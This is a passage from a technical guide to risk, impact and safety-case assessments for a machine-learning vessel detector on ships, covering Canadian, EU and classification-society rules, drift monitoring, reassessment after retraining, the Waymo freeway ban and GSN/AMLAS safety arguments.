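|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0 to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26 to 50% |
| III | High | 51 to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76 to 100% |

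If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose it has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II, but with 61 it stays at Level III.

That one point adds two requirements. In the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a person must make the final decision at Level III, and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, must approve the system. Neither is required at Level II. At Level IV, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must give approval. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments to the directive in June 2025 strengthened the accountability of senior officials and added more detailed impact questions to the tool.

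The weights are debatable too. Questions about data can add 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for effects on people and the environment. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and a department can get the deduction without those 10.

Departments that do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But for risk questions, it makes a system appear safer the less the department knows about it.

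The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publishes the final results in English and French. It must consult its lawyers from the concept stage. At Level II and above, it must also get a peer review and publish the review or a summary.

| Assessment | People consulted | What is published | Who can refuse approval |
|---|---|---|---|
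| NI692 | No field for them | Nothing required | Bureau Veritas, as reviewer |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The organisation identifies interested parties | The organisation decides | Whoever the organisation puts in charge of approval |
| Data protection | Data protection officer; people concerned, where appropriate | Nothing required | Data protection authority, in cases referred to it |
| Article 27 | Nobody required | A summary in an EU database, for public authorities | Nobody in advance |
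| Canada | Lawyers; peer reviewers from Level II | Final results; peer review or summary | Deputy head at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV (2023 text) |

### Two entries for the vessel detector

The next table shows two possible entries, with invented details. They follow the fields in NI692, with a last row added for consultation.

| Field | Officers and crew | Small craft without transponders |
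|---|---|---|
| Use or misuse | Intended use: the detector runs on every watch, and the provider keeps the images for retraining | Foreseeable misuse: the company plans routes as if the detector found every boat |
| Impacts | Officers lose practice at keeping a lookout; the camera records people at work | More ships pass through fishing grounds at night |
| Causes | Officers rarely need to find a boat themselves; no rule on who may watch the recordings | Few small vessels in the data; no transponder signal against which to check the detector; the route is shorter |
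| Consequences | Slower reactions when the detector is off; crew fear discipline | Fishers lose nets, have more near misses, or must pay for lights and transponders; deaths in a collision |
| Mitigation layers | One night watch a week with the screen off; yearly simulator test; masked foredeck; no use of recordings for discipline | Limit on night passages; lower speed in fishing grounds; a shipping lane agreed with fishers |
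| Severity | Lookout skills: high, because other people's lives depend on them. Privacy: medium, and the company can delete the images | High, because deaths are irreversible |
| People consulted | Officers, deck crew, their union | Fishers' associations along the route |

The severity entries include reasons because a rating alone would put a privacy violation and a drowning on the same three-step scale. The Canadian questionnaire also covers how long an effect lasts and whether it is reversible, and a company could add both to its own scale.

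The recordings could also create new legal duties. If the company used AI to evaluate officers' performance from the recordings, that use could be high-risk under Annex III, which covers the monitoring of workers. The company would then have to inform the officers and their representatives before starting, but unlike consultation, this would give them no say in the decision.

### Which findings go back into the risk assessment?

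A finding belongs in the hazard log if it changes how often a dangerous situation arises, how well a mitigation layer works, or how serious the harm would be. Both entries contain such findings.

The hazard log assumes 50 night encounters with small vessels a year. If the detector misses 2% of them, and radar and officer together miss one in 500 of those, the result is one collision in 500 years. Suppose the new routes double the encounters to 100, and officers who are out of practice double the second miss rate to one in 250. The expected number of collisions a year is then

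$$100 \times 0.02 \times \frac{1}{250} = 0.008$$

This is one collision in 125 years, four times the original risk. The detector performs as before, so testing the model would not reveal the increase.

Bureau Veritas recommends monitoring how much operators rely on the system but does not specify a method. To find out whether officers' skills decline, the company could measure how far away they first notice boats in a simulator with the system's screen off, once before installation and then every six months. Without the first measurement, it could not tell a decline from ordinary differences between officers.

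The recordings affect safety less directly. Any missed vessel should trigger a review of the hazard log, but officers may not report one if they expect to be disciplined based on a recording. The risk assessment should therefore cover the effect on reporting, while the loss of privacy itself can stay in the impact assessment.

### Evidence from completed assessments

Little research compares completed AI impact assessments with what later happened, so companies should treat their own predictions as guesses to be checked. Canada publishes its results, which at least makes such research possible. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) lists the employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the federal police among the bodies that have used the questionnaire. The Government of Canada also drew on completed assessments to compile an early version of a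 public register of its AI systems.

The Government of Canada, for example, published a 20-page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning model used in employment insurance, including the department's answers. The system needed no staff training, continuity plan or approval, which matches the requirements for Level I. Level I systems also need no peer review, so no outside expert has to check the answers that produced the low score.

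### Criticism and replies

The most common criticism of impact assessments is that organisations assess themselves. A Canadian department completes its own assessment and, as the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains, selects its own reviewers. Under Article 27, a deployer may rely on an assessment by the provider, which wants to sell the system. There is a case for self-assessment, because outsiders rarely know enough about a system to predict its effects, and a developer can still change the design before there is anything for an outside auditor to examine. These are good reasons to let the company write the first version of the assessment, but they do not justify letting it choose the reviewers.

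The Government of Canada's consultation draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a stronger check, in which peer reviewers would examine the impact assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system. It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff override the system. These records would show whether the assessment's predictions were right.

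Critics also find the ratings vague. Before the 2025 update, Tan and colleagues wrote that most frameworks define risk, impact or harm poorly, and that the Canadian tool lacks a clear taxonomy of impacts to guide its users. A points system makes ratings more consistent, but World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that people can misinterpret scores, especially without good documentation, and that this creates new risks. For example, the level changes between 61 and 62 mitigation points, but a reader who sees only "Level II" would not know how close the system came to Level III. Tan and colleagues also warn that assessors may limit "impact" to what they can compute. For the detector, that would mean counting missed boats and ignoring the fishers' fear of going out at night.

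A third complaint is that the people affected have little influence. A company could never identify the individual owners of the thousands of boats its ship passes, but it knows the ship's routes, and many fishing grounds have an association or a harbour office it could contact. A few fishers could tell the company in an hour that they switch their lights off while hauling nets, which further work on the existing images would not show. Consultation can still be a formality if the company has already bought the system.

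### Does this belong in a safety file?

Some engineers would keep matters such as privacy out of the safety documents. A ship surveyor can judge whether a system misses too many boats but may know nothing about privacy law. A longer file also makes the serious hazards harder to find, and a company might use good privacy protection to excuse a weak collision analysis.

These are good reasons for keeping the documents separate, as NI692 does. They are weaker reasons for leaving the impact assessment out of the review, because the decline in lookout skills is a safety problem that analysts may find only by studying normal use. A sensible division is to copy findings that change a hazard into the hazard log, citing their source, and leave the rest to reviewers who understand employment or data protection.

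If the legal department writes a separate impact assessment and the engineers never read it, the new routes to harm it identifies will not be added to the hazard log. One named person should therefore be responsible for comparing the two documents.

### Signs of a substantive assessment

A company can fill in all five of NI692's fields in an afternoon. The following evidence is harder to produce without doing the work:

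- *An early date.* The company wrote the first version before it signed the contract or fixed the design.
- *A changed decision.* The provider masked the foredeck, for example, or the company dropped a route because of a finding.
- *Effects of normal use.* At least some entries describe harm from a detector that works correctly.
- *Objections and answers.* The document records what fishers and crew said, including points the company rejected and why.
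- *Defined severity.* The scale specifies how many people are affected, how badly and for how long, and the company set it before rating anything.
- *A measurement from before installation.* For lookout skills, this is the distance at which officers noticed boats without the detector.
- *Links to the hazard log.* The entry on small craft refers to hazard H-07, and the log contains the new number of encounters.
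- *Admitted gaps.* The company states which effects it could not assess, such as those on fishers in a country where it found nobody to ask.

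## When must the assessments be redone?

A company should redo its assessments when an assumption behind them stops being true. The hazard log for the vessel detector assumes 50 night encounters with small boats per ship each year, a particular version of the model and a clean lens. The company makes some changes itself, such as retraining the model. It will notice others, such as fishers switching to dimmer lamps, only if it takes measurements that would reveal them.

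### The triggers in NI692

Bureau Veritas may require a new risk, bias or impact assessment in five cases:

- The sensitivity of the data changes, for example because the provider starts to keep pictures of the crew.
- The system's complexity changes, for example because the provider adds a second network that tracks vessels between frames.
- New regulatory requirements appear.
- The operational environment is new, such as a route through fishing grounds.
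- Performance degrades significantly.

The deployer should also specify how often to redo the assessments, such as once a year or at every maintenance update, and what else should trigger a reassessment, such as a new source of data.

The note gives no figure for "significantly", so the deployer needs to choose one. The five cases leave out ordinary retraining, which changes neither the system's complexity nor the sensitivity of its data. Elsewhere, Bureau Veritas says the maintenance report for each update should include a reassessment, which covers retraining.

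The five cases also omit accidents and near misses, unless these reveal a fall in performance. The note's form for significant events has fields for the cause, the affected subsystems and the corrective actions, but not for the event's effect on the risk assessment. In the sample event, radar noise in bad weather causes a false collision warning, and the crew switches to manual control. The corrective actions are to filter the radar data better and retrain the model. A company could complete this form without checking whether its hazard log understated the risk of false warnings, so the company should add a field for that check.

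A stricter rule applies to the operational context, which consists of the system's objectives and uses, its operational envelope and its ODD. If a change affects any of these, the system should get a new approval. For example, if retraining makes the detector better in fog, the provider can install the new version as a maintenance update. But if the company then lowers the ODD's visibility limit from two nautical miles to one, the system needs a new approval.

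### Schedules, changes and events

| Reassessment | What starts it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | A date, such as every January | Anything that goes wrong between dates |
| Change-driven | A new model, camera, route or law | Changes that the company did not make or hear about |
| Event-driven | An accident, near miss or alarm | Failures that nobody notices |

A scheduled review can catch slow changes, but it's easy to just copy last year's document and update the date. A change-driven review is best timed because it happens before the new version goes into service, but the company has to know about the change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers of proprietary language models may update them without notice. The shipping company could have the same problem if the provider sends updates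 by satellite, so its contract should require notice of every new version.

Event-driven reviews rest on the best evidence because they respond to something that has happened. But the detector's most dangerous failure is not showing a boat on the screen, and the crew may never learn that it missed one. The three kinds of review therefore complement each other, and a company that uses only one should have a reason for doing so.

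### Detecting drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the input data, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, after deployment. Bureau Veritas recommends monitoring it but does not specify a measure or an alarm level. One common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI), which compares how often each category occurs in reference data and in recent data:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

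Here *pᵢ* is the share of category *i* in the reference data and *qᵢ* its share in the recent data. If nothing has changed, the index is zero. Suppose 90% of the detector's reference images show day and 10% night, and the ship now sails half its hours in darkness. Then

$$(0.9-0.5)\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + (0.1-0.5)\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.235 + 0.644 = 0.88$$

The customary alarm level is 0.25, a rule of thumb from credit scoring, so this change would set off the alarm.

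The index depends on which data the company uses as the reference. If the company uses the ship's first month in service instead of the training data, and the ship has always sailed half its hours in darkness, the index is zero. The detector was weak at night from the start, and a monitor that only measures later changes cannot reveal this. A company should therefore compare new data with the training data once before the system goes into service, and with data from earlier operations after that.

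In northern Europe, the share of daylight hours can fall from about 70% in June to 35% in December, which gives an index of 0.51. A monitor that uses June as its reference would raise an alarm every winter, and the crew or the provider would soon learn to ignore it. Comparing each month with the same month of the previous year avoids this.

### When drift is harmless and when it is invisible

A high index shows that the input has changed, not that the detector has become worse. If the ship moves to the Mediterranean, the light and water colour change, but the detector may find just as many boats. The move from 90/10 to 50/50 matters because this detector does worse at night. If it worked equally well by day and by night, an index of 0.88 from the same move would be harmless. After an alarm, the detector should therefore be tested under the new conditions before anyone pays for retraining.

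Small changes can affect risk more than large ones. If the share of encounters in fog rises from 5% to 10%, the index is 0.04, far below the alarm level of 0.25. But with the failure rates assumed earlier for the detector, its monitor and the officer, the share of vessels that all three miss almost doubles, from 1.3 to 2.5 in 1,000. A safety engineer should base the alarm level on the effect on risk instead of using 0.25 for everything.

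The index can also be zero while the danger grows. Suppose half of all encounters happen at night and a fifth involve small boats. Local fishers then start working mostly at night, so small boats at night rise from 2% of encounters to 18%, while larger vessels shift towards the day. The overall shares of night encounters and of small boats stay the same, so an index for either one is zero, but an index for the four combinations of vessel size and time of day is 0.83. The company would need to count the boats by radar or by eye, because the detector's output leaves out the ones it misses.

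Performance can fall even when the images do not change. If the company decides that the detector must also report kayaks, leaving a kayak unmarked, which was correct last year, now counts as a miss. The only way to find this kind of drift is to compare the detector's output with the correct answers, or labels.

Labels often arrive late. If a model predicts whether an engine bearing will fail within six months, it may take six months to find out whether the prediction was right. For the detector, somebody has to compare recordings with the radar and the crew's observations. Suppose that takes three months, and the miss rate rises from 2% to 10%. A fleet of 20 ships with about 250 night encounters in that time would miss about 25 boats instead of 5 before anyone saw the first figures. Input monitoring is worth having despite its false alarms, because it needs no labels and gives a result within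 days.

### Retraining for small vessels at night

The sample maintenance report in NI692 describes an update much like the one the vessel detector needs. After feedback from operators, the provider retrained the object detection model on a larger dataset to improve its accuracy for small vessels at night and in moderate fog. The sample only refers to other parts of the note for the test results and the reassessment. The update took place on 15 January 2025, but the monitoring team received the "full maintenance report" on 8 January, so the report could not have covered how the new version worked on board.

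A *change impact analysis* identifies which parts of the documents a change affects. For the vessel detector, it might look like this:

| Document | Entries to reopen | Entries that can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Hazard H-07: causes in the data, likelihood, residual risk; false alarms at night | Power failure; broken lens washer |
| Mitigation layers | Confidence threshold; any monitor that uses the network's internal values; radar and officer as backup | Emergency procedure for the ship |
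| Bias assessment | Results for every slice, including those without a problem before | Reasons for choosing the slices |
| Impact assessment | Lookout skills; privacy of people in the new images; routes through fishing grounds | Severity scale |

The list includes lookout skills because a better detector gives officers even less practice, and routes because the company may use the improvement to justify more night passages.

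After retraining, the company has to estimate again how well the backup works for the boats that the new version misses. This is easy to overlook because the radar and the officer have not changed. Suppose the old version missed five boats a year. The radar and officer always noticed four of them but missed the fifth, a small wooden boat with weak lights, once in 100 times. The backup therefore failed for one in 500 missed boats on average, which is the rate in the hazard log. If the new version detects the four easier boats but still misses the fifth, it misses one boat in 50 and meets its 98% requirement. With the old backup rate, the company would calculate a risk of one collision in 500 years. The actual risk would still be one in 100, because the backup only ever failed for the wooden boat.

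The provider should repeat these tests:

- Detection in 149 night encounters without a miss, or 236 with at most one, on voyages that it did not use for training.
- Recall in every slice.
- False alarms per hour, by day and by night.
- The amount of blur that the detector tolerates.
- The monitor, if it uses the network's internal values, because retraining changes them.

The override test needs only a quick check if the surrounding software is the same. The "Blue Guide", the EU's guidance on product rules, similarly says that a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. Those aspects are hard to identify in a neural network, because retraining can change its answer for any image. Bureau Veritas is stricter and recommends that every update go through each stage of the life cycle, which is the better rule for the model itself.

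To check that performance by day has not fallen, the provider should run both versions on the same images. In the bias assessment, the old version found 349 of 360 vessels by day. Suppose the new one finds 345, missing six that the old version found and finding two that it missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur about 14% of the time, so the difference may be due to chance. But the new version could still be worse, since the 95% upper bound on the fall in recall is 2.4 percentage points.

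The provider should therefore decide in advance how large a fall in the daytime detection rate it will accept, such as one percentage point, and test enough vessels to rule out a larger fall. If the two versions are equally good and disagree as often as in this example, testing about 1,400 daytime vessels gives an 80% chance of passing. Even a one-point fall matters, because it would raise the daytime miss rate from 3% to 4%, which is a third more missed boats.

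The company could also run both versions on board for a few weeks, showing only the old one's output on the screen. People then need to review only the scenes where the two disagree, though this won't reveal boats that both versions miss. The company could then install the new version on two of its 20 ships and keep the old one ready in case it has to switch back.

The need for fresh evidence also limits how often the provider can retrain. The fleet meets enough small boats at night for only about six tests a year, with 149 encounters each, so a provider that retrains every month cannot show from encounters at sea alone that each version meets the requirement.

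### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that this is a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the system was assessed. The rule could apply to the detector on a yacht, but not directly to the one on a cargo ship.

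It is often unclear whether retraining a model means the assessments must be redone. In one of Schnurr's recruitment examples, an employer retrains a model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance for different groups of people shifts slightly. In another, the employer lowers the score needed for the shortlist in the vendor's settings, which changes the risk without changing the code or the training data. The shipping company could do something similar by raising the detector's confidence threshold to reduce false alarms. A reviewer who only checks the model's version number would not notice either threshold change.

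Schnurr recommends that official guidance include criteria and lists of examples, as EU guidance on medical device software already does. The EU's AI Office was still working on its guidelines in June 2026. If a deployer, such as a shipping company, substantially modifies a high-risk system, it becomes the system's provider and takes on all the provider's duties.

The Act also limits how long a notified body's certificate is valid. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the maximum is five years for Annex I systems and four years for Annex III systems, and renewal requires a reassessment. If an Annex I system gets a new version every quarter and none of the changes is substantial, the model in use at the end of the fifth year could be twenty versions later than the one the notified body tested.

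### Changes approved in advance

In the US, the FDA can approve specified future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with three parts: a description of the planned changes; a protocol for the data, retraining, tests, acceptance criteria and release of each update; and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. An update that follows the plan does not need a new submission, but a change outside the plan may need one.

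A plan for the vessel detector could let the provider add night images and retrain the same network up to four times a year. Each version would have to pass the night test and lose no more than one point of recall by day. The plan would not cover a new camera or a lower visibility limit.

Under a similar exception in the AI Act, a change that the provider planned in the first conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in service, the technical documentation must describe the planned changes. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas providers of most Annex III systems assess their own conformity and so, in effect, approve their own plans.

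Schnurr also points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A plan to "improve accuracy with new data" would cover almost any update, so a reviewer should ask for limits that an update could violate.

Even a well-planned change can have unforeseen effects on other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a model to estimate patients' risk before surgery. The provider recalibrates the model under a declared plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses those estimates to set how readily it raises an alarm about a patient on the ward. Because the estimates have shifted, this second system may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Approving changes in advance therefore works better for a model whose output goes only to a person than for one whose output feeds other software.

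### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, which should help with problems like the hospital's. The provider must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for this plan by February 2026. The amended Act calls only for guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for Annex III systems.

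Article 73 also requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for some incidents, such as widespread infringements. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. Quickly installing a retrained model after a collision could break this rule, so the provider should first save a copy of the version that was running, with its settings and recordings.

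### Safety performance indicators

Monitoring produces many figures, and a company needs to know which of them would undermine its case that the system is safe. The American standard for autonomous products, UL 4600, uses *safety performance indicators*, which link each measurement to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement passes its limit, the claim is in doubt and the company has to review the argument. The next table gives possible indicators for the detector.

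| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The detector warns of 98% of small vessels in time at night | Missed or late warnings in 50 encounters | 2 |
| A ship meets about 50 such vessels a year | Encounters per ship in twelve months | 65 |
| The lens is clean enough | Hours per month in the degraded state | 10 |
| Officers hear the warnings | Watches with the alarm muted | 0 |

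Only the first indicator measures the model. The second would reveal that the company had moved its ships to busier fishing grounds.

The first limit is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and catching a worse detector. A detector that misses 2% of vessels will exceed it in about 8% of blocks of 50 encounters, and one that misses 10% will exceed it in about 89%. A single ship takes a year to complete a block, which is too slow. Pooling encounters across the fleet completes one in less than three weeks, but it produces one or two false alarms a year and can hide one ship with a badly aimed camera. The company should therefore check both the fleet total and each ship's own count.

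Lee and colleagues propose software that updates a safety case after each round of design or testing, and keeps the links between risks, safeguards and results. Assessors would check the case with a second tool, and a registry would store each approved version. The paper's case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it gives little evidence of how well this would work for machinery. Automatic updates also create a risk that a figure in the document will change from 98% to 96% before an engineer has decided whether the ship is safe enough at 96%.

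### Waymo's freeway suspension

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the ODD in which Waymo's driverless taxis may operate. After the DMV approved an amended ODD on 21 November 2025, Waymo revised the passenger safety plan it files with the California Public Utilities Commission. This change-driven update resembles the new approval that NI692 recommends when the operational context changes.

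A year later, on 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways because of "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the cars continued to enter construction zones. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

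Waymo also stopped its freeway rides outside California. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Going beyond the order made sense because a weakness in the software would probably affect cars in Phoenix too.

On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls. They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo said that these entries had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still developing a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering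 its robotaxis*.

A company that reassessed risk only after crashes would therefore have had no reason to act. Waymo's crash record is good, but an average over millions of miles is almost no evidence of how safe road workers are behind a row of cones. An indicator that counted entries into closed lanes, with a limit of zero, would have flagged the problem at the first entry.

A restriction works only if the system or its operator can reliably detect when it applies. A ban only on freeways with closed lanes would depend on the cars recognising closed lanes, which they had failed to do. Banning all freeways avoids this problem, although most freeway miles contain no construction.

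Waymo needs convincing evidence that its remedy works to get the ban lifted. By the rule of three, showing that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures would take about 3,000 closures without an entry. The order covers "operating or testing" driverless vehicles, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026), so Waymo would apparently have to collect this evidence in simulation, on closed tracks or with a human driver in the car.

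In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began to examine whether that recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrected software. The correction may still have worked, because the fleet may have driven many more miles since then and people may have become more likely to report incidents. A fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after the update, so a company should start counting these encounters before it installs a correction.

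## What does a reviewer check in the documents?

A reviewer checks whether the evidence in the documents supports the company's safety claims and comes from the version of the system in use. The reviewer starts from a claim, finds the argument for it, and reads the records behind that argument. Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about an object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts people can trust, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

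The claim "The detector is reliable at night" is too vague to review, because no test result would contradict it. A reviewer can assess a more specific claim, such as that at night the detector warns of at least 98% of small vessels on a collision course before they come within 1.7 nautical miles. To judge the argument, the reviewer can ask whether the same evidence could easily have appeared even if the claim were false. To judge the evidence, the reviewer should read the list of test encounters instead of relying on a summary.

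Companies often leave the argument unwritten, which makes its faults easy to miss. According to the sample evaluation report in NI692, accuracy above 0.90 suggests "reliable classification across conditions". That accuracy is an average, so it cannot support a claim about every condition, and the sample model is less accurate in low light.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the usual notation for diagrams of safety arguments. A rectangle contains a claim, called a *goal*. A parallelogram contains a *strategy*, which explains how the author divides a goal into smaller ones, and a circle contains a *solution*, which refers to the evidence. Other shapes show the context, assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support.

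In words, a small diagram for the vessel detector might look like this:

- *Goal 1*: The detector warns of at least 98% of small vessels in time at night.
  - *Context*: The operational design domain; a ship's speed of 15 knots.
  - *Strategy*: Argue separately about tests before installation and performance in service.
    - *Goal 2*: The installed version met the requirement in tests.
      - *Assumption*: The test encounters resemble those on the ship's routes.
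      - *Solution*: Report on 149 encounters without a miss.
    - *Goal 3*: The detector continues to meet the requirement in service.
      - *Diamond*: No evidence yet.

A reader can see immediately that half of the argument has no support. The diagram also makes it harder to overlook the assumption under Goal 2. If all 149 encounters were with steel trawlers, the report is weak evidence about small wooden boats.

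A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument, because a line between two boxes shows only that the author thinks one supports the other. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) distinguish checks of an argument's structure from checks of its content, and describe software tools that help with both. Software can easily find a goal with no evidence below it, but only someone who knows the boats can judge whether encounters off Norway are relevant to a route along West Africa.

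### The argument patterns in AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues provide a partly completed GSN diagram, called an argument pattern, for each of the six stages of AMLAS. Developers fill in their own requirements, data and results. Together, the six completed diagrams form the safety case for the ML component.

| Stage | Main claim | Supporting records |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, component and environment; allocated requirements |
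| Requirements | The model satisfies these requirements, which developers have correctly translated into testable ones | ML safety requirements; results of expert review or simulation |
| Data | The data for development, testing and verification are sufficient | Data requirements and their justification; data generation log; validation results |
| Learning | The developers built the model in a suitable way | Development log; internal test results |
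| Verification | The model meets each safety requirement on data that the developers have not seen | Verification log and results |
| Deployment | The component still meets its requirements in the whole system and in operation | Integration test results; log of erroneous behaviour |

The logs help a reviewer because they record decisions as well as results. For example, a development log might show that the developers chose a confidence threshold to keep false alarms below a certain number. The reviewer can then ask how many more boats the detector misses at that threshold.

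The patterns leave some of the hardest work to the company. The scoping pattern assumes that engineers correctly derived the component's requirements from the hazards of the whole system. The evidence for this belongs in the whole system's safety case, which a shipping company that follows only NI692 may not have.

### The evidence for each assessment

The next table applies the same approach to the five risk management documents in NI692. A company can answer the table's questions quickly only if it has done the work.

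| Document | Claim | Records expected | Question that exposes a gap | Sign of a weak file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company has found the important hazards, and the remaining risk is acceptable | System description; method of hazard analysis; hazard log; risk target set in advance | How do you know that no important hazard is missing? | Entries for overfitting and wrong labels, but none for a collision |
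| Mitigation layers | The layers keep the risk below the target, even in the conditions where the model is weakest | Failure rate of each layer by condition; tests on cases that other layers missed; reasons for leaving layers out | What happens to all the layers in fog? | Average failure rates multiplied together |
| Bias assessment | The system meets its minimum performance in every important slice, or the company restricts its use | Slices chosen in advance; counts and intervals; tests of causes; results after correction | How many small boats at night were in the test? | "None identified", with no list of what the company examined |
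| Impact assessment | The company knows whom the system affects, including when it works as intended | Uses and misuses; notes of consultations; severity scale; findings copied to the hazard log | What did you change because of this assessment? | Every entry describes a malfunction |
| Reassessment | The other four documents describe the system now in use | List of versions; triggers with figures; event reports; change impact analyses; new test results | Which version is running today, and which one did you test? | Last year's text with a new date |

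The best answer to any of these questions is a record that already exists. If an engineer gives a convincing explanation that is missing from the file, the reviewer should ask the company to add it, because the next reviewer may not meet that engineer.

The signs of weakness are reasons to look more closely, but they do not prove that the system is unsafe. A small provider may have a good detector but poor paperwork. The reviewer still cannot accept the claim, because the paperwork does not show whether the detector is good or bad.

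### Following one hazard through the file

*Traceability* means that a reader can follow a hazard to everything the company did about it, and follow any test or safeguard back to the hazard that made it necessary. The table traces hazard H-07, a failure to warn of a small vessel at night, through an invented file.

| Link | Entry in the file | What the reviewer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | H-07: no warning before the vessel comes within 1.7 nautical miles | The ship's speed here and in the operational context |
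| Requirement | Warn of at least 98% of these vessels in time | The figure here and in the test plan |
| Data | Night images of small boats from fishing grounds | The number of such images in the dataset's description |
| Test | 149 encounters without a miss | The model version tested and the one on board; the date when the company fixed the number of encounters |
| Safeguard | Alarm when the radar tracks a vessel that the detector has not marked | Results for boats that the detector missed |
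| Log | Missed or late warnings in each block of 50 encounters | Recent entries, to see whether anyone is counting |
| Owner | Provider's safety engineer | Whether this person still has the job and knows about the entry |

If the company raises the ship's speed to 18 knots, the two vessels can close at up to 28 knots, which covers almost 1.9 nautical miles in four minutes. The hazard log, the requirement and the test would still agree with each other, but the distance in all three would be out of date.

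Reviewers can practise this check on the sample tables in NI692. The sample system may operate at night, but most of its images show daylight. The sample risk assessment, which is a separate example, lists "Training data is similar to real-world data" as a mitigation layer against unrepresentative data. A reviewer who found this mismatch in one company's file should reject the mitigation entry.

Working backwards from the records can reveal hazards that the analysts missed. If the event log contains an alarm that the crew could not switch off, and nothing in the hazard log covers it, the analysis is incomplete. This only works while the records exist. Bureau Veritas recommends keeping logs long enough for audits and investigations after incidents. If the company deletes live data after 12 months, as in the note's sample, nobody can recount the encounters from voyages two years ago.

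### Independence and the power to reject

People who built a system tend to look for evidence that it works, so a reviewer should be independent of them. Bureau Veritas asks companies to record conflicts of interest for each role. One of its examples is a provider that also supplies the training data, as the vessel detector's provider does. In another, a data provider helps evaluate the model, and the remedy is for an independent team to review the data.

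A separate organisation may also be under pressure. A shipping company chooses and pays its classification society, so the society's reviewer is independent of the provider's engineers but has a commercial relationship with the shipping company.

Independence also achieves little if the reviewer cannot reject anything. Under NI692, the acceptance criteria for the running system should be justifiable and as strict as possible, and the society can reject them. The note does not explicitly let the society reject the criteria for the provider's earlier tests, such as the accuracy of 0.90.

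A reviewer should compare each criterion with the hazard log, not with what seems normal for the industry. For example, the error limit of 0.08 in the note's sample operation log may look strict, but if the vessel detector's company used it as a limit on missed boats, that limit would allow four times as many misses as the requirement for H-07.

### A published safety case: SMIRK

Most safety cases are confidential, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the ML component of SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for a simulated car. When the radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network determines whether it is a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly filter, rejects images that differ too much from the training data, so that the car does not brake for a cone. SMIRK works only on a rural single-lane road, in clear daylight,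 at up to 70 km/h and with no more than one pedestrian. Even for this simple setting, the safety case contains all 34 artefacts that AMLAS prescribes.

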